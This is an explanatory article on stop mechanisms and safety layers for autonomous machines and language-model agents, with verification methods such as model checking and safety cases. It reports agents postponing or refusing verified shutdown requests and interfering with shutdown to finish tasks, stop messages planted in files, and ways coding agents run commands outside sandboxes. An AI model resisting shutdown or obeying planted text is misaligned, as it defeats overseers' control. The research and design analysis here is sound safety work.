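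*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) puts the pause between the car's first stop and its second movement at about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed at least their override before it moved again. They would probably have refused, because one of them later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood.

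The car had just struck something it couldn't locate, and waiting a minute with its hazard lights on would have done little harm. Pulling over is often sensible, since other traffic can hit a car stopped in a lane, but here staying put would have been the safer default. That would have been true even if no assistant had answered, as happened to many Waymo cars during the San Francisco power failure.

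### Do language models stop when told to?

After a stop request, a language model can ask in words to continue or simply carry on. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each happens with language-model agents, which work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results.

The method turns a record of an agent's work into a test. A program cuts the record at some point, inserts a stop request and records how the model responds. Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of faults in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which contains developers' recorded sessions with coding agents. They tested seven models at ten points in each record with six stop requests, which makes 63,000 tests. The requests were:

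- a plain instruction to stop;
- an emergency halt from a human overseer;
- a production failure that required the agent's resources;
- a scheduled shutdown;
- a cancellation by the team that had requested the task;
- a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes.

Each request carried a digital signature made with a private key that only the operator's side held. The signature covered the wording, the task and the time, so an altered request, or one copied from another task, would fail the check. The model had received a fingerprint of the operator's key beforehand. It could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or have the surrounding program check the signature. A model that stopped without checking counted as compliant.

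Biyani and colleagues classed a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or proposed further work on the task. The table gives the percentage of such responses.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
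| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

These rates leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or wrongly formatted ones. A safety engineer would count those as failures too, because no stop registered. By that count, the models failed to stop in 3.2% of responses on SWE-bench, 9.7% on Terminal-Bench and 3.3% on SWE-chat. Fable 5 had no non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, but it still failed to register a stop in 6.1% of its responses there.

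Some of the non-compliance looks like models selecting the wrong answer by mistake. Qwen's highest non-compliance rate on SWE-chat, 18.2%, came after the plain instruction to stop. In 46% of all models' labelled non-compliant responses to that instruction, the model said it accepted the stop but then selected "postpone".

Other responses openly put the task first, including 26% of the labelled non-compliant responses on SWE-chat. After one scheduled shutdown request, Kimi confirmed the signature but still postponed stopping because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. It treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in those cases. A separate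 language model assigned these labels, which describe what the models wrote and can't establish why they continued.

On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant models issued the next command without refusing, so a program that checks only for refusals would miss them. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the program had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine, although the models obtained that confirmation in 74% of all responses there.

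### Without the signature check

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without a signature or trusted operator, testing each request at one point in each task. They report that non-compliance on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen, from 3.9% to 29.1% for Kimi and from 0% to 23.0% for Fable 5. These comparisons mix two scoring methods, because the runs without the signature check count every reply that didn't register a stop as non-compliant. The table below applies that stricter count to both sets of Terminal-Bench runs. Its last column covers a different test, in which the model should not have stopped.

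| Model | No stop registered, with check | No stop registered, without check | Stops on planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

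Six of the seven models still stopped more reliably with the check, but DeepSeek did much worse. The check requires a more elaborate reply, which may have given DeepSeek more ways to answer in a form the program couldn't read.

Without signatures, the wording of a stop message strongly affected whether the models obeyed it. On Terminal-Bench, they failed to stop after 31.1% of budget warnings but only 3.1% of messages that invoked a human overseer. Anyone can write such a message. Biyani and colleagues planted it in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks. The agents should have ignored it there because no operator had sent it. Gemini, which almost always obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Qwen stopped for none, but it also ignored many genuine requests. Biyani and colleagues report no tests of planted requests with the signature check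 available, so it is unknown whether the check would have prevented the false stops.

Stopping needlessly is usually a less serious failure than not stopping when necessary. But if text in a file can halt an agent, anyone who can write to that file can halt the agent at any time, perhaps halfway through moving records between databases.

If every stop requires a signature, a colleague who sees an agent deleting the wrong files may be unable to stop it because they don't have the key. Anyone can press the red stop button on a truck, and designers can make an agent as easy to stop by giving stop requests a separate channel, such as a control in the program that runs the agent. The program halts the agent first and then checks who pressed the control. Text in a file never counts as a stop request. With this design, authentication matters most when someone wants to release the stop.

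All these tests replayed earlier work, and on SWE-chat the record could come from a different model than the one being tested. The program blocked the task commands that models proposed, so the results measure how a model answers, not whether a running agent would halt. All three collections involve software work. The tests also can't detect an agent that would stop when told but tries to prevent anyone from telling it. Models may also behave differently in a test. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation, and their average scores were about 0.95 or more for the benchmark transcripts and 0.79 for the SWE-chat ones. Replays of real sessions looked more like ordinary work to those judges.

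### Unclear instructions or something more?

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that several of thirteen language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some cases despite an explicit instruction not to interfere.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this behaviour to unclear instructions. The researchers rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next one would shut it down. If it did anything other than immediately make that request, even try to save its answers, they counted the response as a failure.

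With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. With advance instructions to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When the instructions also gave the shutdown priority over everything else, it complied in all 1,000. This last version also explained how to comply, because the model had sometimes stopped responding, apparently to accept the shutdown. Compliance stayed at 100% when the researchers told the model that a newer one would replace it. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the clarified instructions. When the shutdown came only after the maths was done, all three models complied even with the original instructions.

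The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. They also tried clarified instructions written by Palisade Research, the group behind the earlier finding. These worked less well than the researchers' own, so instructions that seem clear to the person who wrote them may not be clear enough.

In the comments on the post, one reader objects that the model may still reason that staying on helps it finish, but give more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. Another commenter replies that a general drive to survive isn't needed to explain the results, because being shut down would have prevented the model from finishing this task. They agree on much of what happened, but differ on whether reasoning from one task to "avoid shutdown" is a warning about more capable models or just what anyone should expect from conflicting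 instructions.

ShutdownMod supports part of DeepMind's explanation, since most models stopped more reliably when they could find out who had sent the request. Doubt about the sender can't explain a refusal that follows a confirmed signature. But Biyani and colleagues left another ambiguity in their instructions, which offer postponing and refusing as available answers and don't say that a verified stop takes priority over the task. A model that postpones the stop to submit its work disobeys the request but doesn't violate any stated priority. Repeating the tests with one added sentence on priority would show how much of the remaining non-compliance DeepMind's explanation accounts for.

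A safety layer has to work whichever explanation is right.

### Rules for a model's requests

The following four rules apply to any learned controller, whether it drives a truck or operates software. They are a synthesis and don't come from a single standard.

The system should treat a request to continue as information, not as permission. If the truck's network reports a strip of film ahead, the system can log the report and send a worker to look, but the report must not clear the stop. If such a network tells film from a leg better than the scanner does, engineers can still use one by building it into the monitor with its own sensor, after measuring how often it errs in the scenes that trip the scanner. They then know its error rate before anyone relies on it, which they wouldn't if the system accepted a controller's requests during operation.

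*The controller should be able to ask for a more cautious state at any time.* It should need no approval to slow down, give up access to files or halt, because a mistaken request to do so usually causes only a delay. The designers have to specify which changes qualify. The Cruise car's second movement was meant to take it to a safer place, but it required driving. While a stop is in force, any action that moves the machine or changes data should count as relaxing the stop, whatever its purpose.

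The system should send every request to relax a stop to an independent check or an authorised person. Another copy of the same model is a poor check, since it is likely to make the same mistake. A person should see the camera image or the exact command as well as the model's description of it. The procedure for operators' requests then applies, and the model can never be the approver.

A refusal should also hold when the model repeats its request. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 2% of dangerous requests. If the model can reword a request and submit it 20 times, and the reviewer judges each version independently, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The system should therefore link repeated requests and reopen a refusal only when it receives new evidence from outside the model.

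*The surrounding program should enforce the stop, not the prompt.* The prompt, which is the instructions the model receives, can only make stopping more likely. The program can withhold every further command whatever the model replies, as the test program in ShutdownMod did. In live use, it should also complete or undo any half-finished operation, save the work and revoke the agent's access to every service it uses. Automatic saving removes one of the reasons models gave for postponing. The prompt should still say that a stop outranks the task, because an agent that cooperates leaves less to clean up.

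### How coding agents ask to leave a sandbox

Some coding agents already have a formal way to request a bypass. They run commands in a **sandbox**, which limits the files and network addresses the commands can reach. Some legitimate tools don't work under these limits, so an agent can ask to run a command outside the sandbox.

In its October 2026 documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic describes a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces, although users have to turn it on. If a command fails inside it, the model may request a retry outside. The response depends on the permission mode:

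- In manual mode, and in a mode that accepts file edits automatically, the program asks the user.
- In auto mode, a separate classifier model evaluates the command.
- In "don't ask" mode, the program refuses.
- In the mode that bypasses permissions, the command runs without a question.

Manual mode follows the rule of asking an authorised person. Auto mode adds a separate check by a classifier, but the check is less independent if the classifier makes the same errors as the agent. In bypass mode, the model's request is enough to authorise continuing unless the user has added a rule that always requires a question. Similarly, if a user has already allowed a type of command, that permission also covers a retry outside the sandbox. The user may not have intended this if they approved the command with the sandbox in mind.

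Administrators can remove the option. The program then ignores the model's requests to leave the sandbox and any settings in a project's own files that would loosen it. Commands that administrators have listed as exceptions still run outside the sandbox. The sandbox covers only shell commands, and the agent's built-in file tools follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it by default, so administrators who depend on it need a second setting that makes the program exit instead.

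OpenAI's *Codex* documentation also describes a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with network access off by default, and an approval policy that determines when the agent must stop and ask. According to OpenAI, administrators can restrict which approval policies and sandbox modes users may choose. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's own configuration, which permits only modes that keep Codex inside the sandbox.

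Codex can also send approval requests to an automatic reviewer. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that if a user overrides a refusal, the reviewer takes the override into account but can refuse again when policy doesn't let users overturn that kind of refusal. Such a refusal is nearly impossible for the user to bypass, but an administrator can change the policy.

Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a simpler arrangement. By default, the agent can ask to run a command that is incompatible with the sandbox on the host computer, and the user decides. If a setting disables these requests, the command fails unless someone has already listed it as an exception. An exception list lets people judge a command before an agent is waiting for an answer, but a listed command runs outside the sandbox every time, so the list should be short and specific.

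## How can a layered design with overrides be verified?

Engineers need to verify the stops and the overrides together, because a safety layer that works perfectly by itself may fail when someone uses an override, such as a coding agent's exception list or an engineer's key to a truck. They have to show that a non-bypassable stop condition always brings the system to its safe state within a stated time, whatever the learned controller commands or operators request.

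### The claim as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time. It expresses the claim as

G(s → F[0,T] safe).

Here s is true when the non-bypassable stop condition holds, and "safe" is true when the system is in its safe state. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,T] means "at some moment within the next T seconds". A warehouse truck that travels at 3 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s² takes one second to stop. If its safety program runs every 0.1 seconds, it may detect the stop condition up to 0.1 seconds late, so a T of 1.2 seconds leaves a small margin.

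Engineers leave commands and requests unrestricted in the model instead of including them in the formula, so the formula has to hold for every possible sequence of them.

The formula would allow the truck to stop and drive off again, as long as it stopped once every 1.2 seconds. Engineers therefore add a second property, which requires the truck to stay stopped until the condition has cleared and a person has reset it. They also have to define s as the condition itself, such as a person in front of the truck. If s were the monitor's output, a truck with a broken monitor that never detected anyone would satisfy the formula.

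*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) used a formula of the same form for two connected water tanks. Whenever the level in one tank fell to 0.12 metres, it had to reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units. In one simulation, the main controller never added water. The level fell, and the safety layer took over only at the last moment when it could still meet the deadline.

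### A stop and an override in the same cycle

Suppose the truck's safety program has three states:

- Running: the network drives.
- Stopped: the brakes are on.
- Override: an engineer moves the truck at a crawl with a hold-to-run control while its scanner is broken.

Every tenth of a second, the program reads its inputs and chooses the next state. One input is the red button, which nobody may bypass. Another is the hold-to-run control, which counts as an override request for as long as the engineer presses it. The programmer writes two rules, which run in this order:

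1. If the red button is in, set the next state to Stopped.
2. If the engineer is pressing the control, set the next state to Override.

While the truck is standing still, the engineer presses the control and, in the same cycle, a colleague who has seen someone behind the load presses the red button. The first rule sets the next state to Stopped, then the second replaces it with Override, and the truck starts to crawl. Both inputs remain on, so this repeats every cycle. The stop has no effect until the engineer lets go or the override reaches its limit, which could take far longer than 1.2 seconds.

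The programmer removes the fault by giving the red button fixed priority. If the button is pushed in, the program sets the next state to Stopped and skips the second rule. The table shows what each version does when the truck is in the Stopped state.

| Red button in? | Override request? | Next state, wrong order | Next state, fixed priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Stopped | Stopped |
| Yes | No | Stopped | Stopped |
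| No | Yes | Override | Override |
| Yes | Yes | Override | Stopped |

With fixed priority, the next state is Stopped whenever the button is in. This holds for all six combinations of the three states with or without a request. The network's command can't change the result because neither rule uses it.

A test that presses both controls would reveal this fault, but a similar one could be much harder to find. Suppose the stop and the request are radio messages that each last one cycle. The wrong order loses the stop message only if both arrive in the same tenth of a second. If each arrives at random once an hour on average, this happens about once every four years. Radio stops also need a latch, or a request one cycle later would succeed.

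If engineers verified a model with only the Running and Stopped states, both versions of the program would pass, since they differ only when someone requests an override. The verified model should therefore include the override path and every other way to affect a stop, such as a remote console, a maintenance mode, or switching the truck off and on. If a technician can change the braking figure, it has to be variable in the model too, or the proof will apply only to the original figure.

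### Searching every state

**Model checking** software explores every state that a model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of inputs that caused it. For the faulty truck program, that would be the cycle with both controls pressed. If the model is small enough to search and matches the real program, the software can prove that no such sequence exists. Each additional yes-or-no signal can double the number of states, so 30 signals can produce about a billion.

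Software can also turn a temporal-logic formula into a monitor that runs on the machine. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Abate, Feron and Coogan, describes a monitor that detects when a violation has become certain. For example, it would detect that the truck had kept moving for more than 1.2 seconds after someone pressed the red button. By then it is too late to prevent the violation, so the paper's safety layer also predicts the machine's motion. It accepts a plan only if the plan leads back to a region where the backup controller can satisfy the formula indefinitely.

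The proof treats the main controller as untrusted, so it also covers commands from a human operator. It doesn't cover a switch that turns the safety layer off, so a design with such a switch also needs the state-machine analysis.

### Proofs about continuous motion

A truck's speed and position change continuously, so software can't list all their values. A **theorem prover**, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can prove a result for all of them at once.

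For example, let the margin be the gap to a stationary obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the deceleration. While the truck brakes, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the braking distance shrinks at the rate vb/b = v, so the margin stays constant. If it is positive when braking begins, it is still positive when the truck stops, so the truck has not hit the obstacle. This holds for every speed and distance, but only if the brakes deliver at least b.

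In *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues used the theorem prover Coq to build a safety layer for ACAS X, which advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid collisions with other aircraft. They proved how much vertical separation a sequence of instructions guarantees. The layer lets ACAS X give its own advice until waiting longer could leave no guaranteed way to keep the aircraft at least 100 feet apart vertically as they pass.

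A simplified case shows why the pilot has to be part of the model. Two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and one pilot is instructed to descend at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) to create 100 feet of separation. The pilot may take 5 seconds to respond. If the aircraft then accelerates downwards at 0.25 g, it reaches the instructed rate after 3.1 seconds, having descended 39 feet. The remaining 61 feet take 2.4 seconds. The instruction therefore guarantees the separation only if the aircraft are at least 10.6 seconds from meeting when it is given.

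Kouskoulas and colleagues tested the layer in simulated encounters where ACAS X's advice could lead a pilot who followed it into a collision. When the sensor noise stayed within the model's limits, the layer prevented every near-collision. They then configured the layer for perfect measurements but gave it realistic noise. This noise could make the distance between the aircraft appear to grow from 50 to 800 feet while it actually fell from 600 to 500. In this test, near-collisions occurred in about 45% of encounters, compared with about 90% for ACAS X alone.

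The layer was still useful when its assumptions failed, but its guarantee no longer applied. These percentages are for deliberately dangerous encounters, not ordinary flights. The tests also used a 2016 version of ACAS X, and later versions have more stable tracking.

Including a neural network in such a proof is much harder. *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, by Mitsch, explains that tools that check only the network can't establish how the whole machine will behave. Tools that analyse the network and its surroundings together accumulate approximations, which in practice limits their results to a few seconds of motion. Mitsch proposes proving which commands are safe in each situation and then checking that the network stays within those limits. If it doesn't, the counterexamples can guide retraining. The proposal is a sketch without experimental results.

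### Checking the backup plan while the machine runs

The basic Simplex design needs a backup controller that engineers have already proved safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan during operation. In every cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
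2. The backup controller adds further commands to make a plan. The plan must end in something the machine can safely do forever, such as stand still.
3. The safety layer simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the layer stores it and sends the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the layer discards it and sends the next command from the stored plan.

The machine therefore always has a checked plan that starts from its current state. Even if both controllers malfunction, the machine stays safe as long as it starts with a safe plan and the layer's check is correct. The check relies on an accurate model of the machine.

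An override can break this guarantee even if it disables nothing. If an operator drives for two seconds and then hands back control, the rest of the stored plan no longer fits the machine's position and speed. The operator's commands should go through the same check, so that the layer always has a usable plan.

Mehmood and colleagues simulated groups of F-16s that each tried to fly straight across a circle and would have met in the middle. The safety layer had to keep all the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart. The backup controller consisted of neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft at a time.

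| Number of aircraft | Closest distance without Black-Box Simplex | Closest distance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but made much larger detours than necessary. With fifteen, the layer kept the aircraft apart by half a foot more than the separation limit. The layer simulated only one future for each plan and didn't account for wind or sensor error, so a real aircraft would need a larger buffer.

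Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If the work grows in proportion to the number of aircraft, simulating 30 seconds of flight for fifteen would take about 8 seconds, which is longer than the 2 seconds between the layer's decisions. The layer would remain safe by following its stored plan, but the main controller would seldom be in control. Checks on simpler machines can be much faster. For seven simulated robots, a check that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

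Maderbacher and colleagues prove the backup controller safe in a small region and enlarge that region during operation. When a command from the main controller would take the system outside it, software tries to prove that the backup controller could still recover. If the proof fails, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the region and adds it to the backup controller. If it finds none, the backup controller takes over.

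They tested this with a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. Computing the first region took about 20 minutes, and each later proof took less than a second. After the first few laps, the software needed about 40 new proofs per lap. Finding new command sequences took 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 hours for ten of Silverstone, so they recommend doing that search in a simulator before deployment. The model let the car change speed instantly, so the study is more a test of the method than evidence about real cars.

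Each enlargement relaxes a stop condition while the machine is running. A technician does the same by raising a threshold, but here the software must prove the change is safe before it takes effect.

### When the real machine differs from the model

*SOTER*, by Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, shows how a timing error can void a proven safety guarantee. It presents a programming framework for robots that generates the switching logic automatically. The framework's safety theorem requires the monitor and the backup controller to run at fixed intervals. The monitor looks two intervals ahead, so the backup controller has time to run at least once before the robot could leave the safe region.

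In 104 hours of simulation, a surveillance drone's backup controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer ran the backup controller too late. If the 109 cases don't include the crashes, the safety layer failed in 34 of 143 dangerous situations, or about 24%.

The crashes are consistent with the theorem because the computer had violated one of its conditions. SOTER also includes a tool that tries different orders in which the programs could run, but it considers only schedules that respect the assumed timing, so it presumably couldn't have revealed this problem. Desai and colleagues believe an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent the crashes, but they had not yet tested one.

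Hardware can also differ from the model. A program may correctly command the truck to brake, but a relay with welded contacts can keep the motor running. Mitsch describes a second monitor that can catch some of these differences by checking whether the machine still behaves as assumed in the proof. If the truck commands braking at 3 m/s² but measures only 2 m/s², it could reduce its top speed from 3 to about 2.4 m/s to keep its braking distance within the original 1.5 metres.

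No such monitor can reveal a hazard that nobody included in the model, such as the beam at head height. Engineers have to look for missing hazards in other ways, for example by studying incidents and asking the people who work in the aisle.

### Testing the real system

**Fault injection** means deliberately causing a fault to test whether the safety layer handles it. Desai and colleagues put errors into their drone's route planner so that it sometimes planned a route through an obstacle, but they don't report how many of these routes the layer caught. On the truck, engineers could freeze the scanner's last reading, delay its messages, crash the network's computer, or have a faulty console send override requests continuously.

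Engineers should also test the monitor separately from the learned controller. A good controller rarely creates dangerous situations, so even many hours of driving barely test the monitor. They can instead feed the monitor recorded and artificial scanner readings and count how often it misses a person or stops unnecessarily.

After installation, the truck needs regular **proof tests**, which are physical checks for hidden failures. Suppose a relay develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. With yearly tests, each fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the relay is not working 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

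More frequent testing can reduce protection if the machine keeps running during the tests. Suppose each test requires bypassing the protection for one hour. With monthly tests, the protection is unavailable about 0.55% of the time. Weekly tests raise this to 0.69%, because the extra bypasses add more downtime than is saved by finding failures sooner. The warehouse can avoid this problem by testing the truck while it is out of service.

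Bypasses need an end-to-end test of their own. An engineer activates the real override, keeps the control pressed past the time limit, and measures whether the truck brakes. After the reset, the engineer puts a test object in front of the scanner to check that the protection has returned, because a display can show "bypass off" while the scanner's signal is still disconnected. The test should be repeated under conditions that could defeat the timer:

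- The engineer makes a second request just before the first expires.
- Someone changes the truck's clock.
- The truck loses power during the override and starts again.
- The console that requested the override loses its connection.

### How many tests are enough?

If a layer fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is no more than about 3/n. To claim no more than 1 failure per 10,000 demands at that confidence, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) gives about 46,000 for the same claim at 99% confidence.

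If one trial fails, engineers would need about 47,000 trials in total, rather than 30,000, with no other failures to support the same claim at 95% confidence. If they fix the fault instead, they have a new version and have to start counting again.

The trials must also be independent and resemble the situations the truck will face. Stopping 30,000 times for the same box in the same place provides little evidence about people who step out from behind a rack. Even a well-designed set of trials will probably miss a fault that appears in one demand in a million, such as one triggered by two radio messages arriving in the same cycle. Model checking can find such a fault quickly if the model includes the messages.

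How long this takes depends heavily on where the trials come from. SOTER's backup controllers took over about once per hour of simulated flight, so 30,000 takeovers would need more than three years of flying. A monitor that receives one artificial scene per second could complete 30,000 trials in under nine hours, but those trials would test only the monitor, not the brakes or the switch to the backup controller.

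### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A **safety case** is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the truck, it could connect four claims:

1. In the model, every non-bypassable stop leads to the safe state in time, whatever anyone requests. Model checking and the braking proof support this.
2. The real truck matches the model. The evidence comes from brake measurements, timing tests, fault injection and proof tests.
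3. The monitor detects the stop conditions often enough, as the statistical trials show.
4. The list of hazards is complete enough for this warehouse, which depends on hazard analysis and incident records.

All four have to hold. Even extensive testing of the monitor can't make up for a hazard left out of the analysis, and a correct proof is of little use if the real brakes are weaker than those in the model.

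For a computer-based safety system at a nuclear site, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects evidence of high-quality work at every stage from specification to commissioning. It also expects people independent of the system's suppliers to examine the finished product thoroughly, preferably with different methods. ONR considers 1 failure in 10,000 demands the lowest failure rate that current techniques can justify claiming for any single computer-based safety system. Where the most important safety functions require two different systems and one uses a computer, it expects the other not to.

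When something changes, every part of the safety case that relied on it has to be rechecked. New brakes or a smoother floor affect the braking figure. A higher top speed changes the stopping time, and a new remote console adds an override path that the model doesn't contain.

Retraining the network can leave the safety layer's proof intact, but other parts of the safety case may need new evidence. The new network may get into dangerous situations ten times as often, which would make accidents ten times as frequent even if the layer's failure rate stayed the same. It may also bring the truck into situations that the statistical trials didn't represent. A monitor that compares camera images with the training data needs to be updated and retested. If only the network protects people from beams at head height, engineers have to repeat all the tests of that ability.

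Finding an error can reopen the case even when nothing has changed. ONR says that if independent checks find a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, re-examine how the system was produced, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. For example, if reviewers found that an override request could cancel the red button, the engineers should check the order of the rules for every other stop on the truck.
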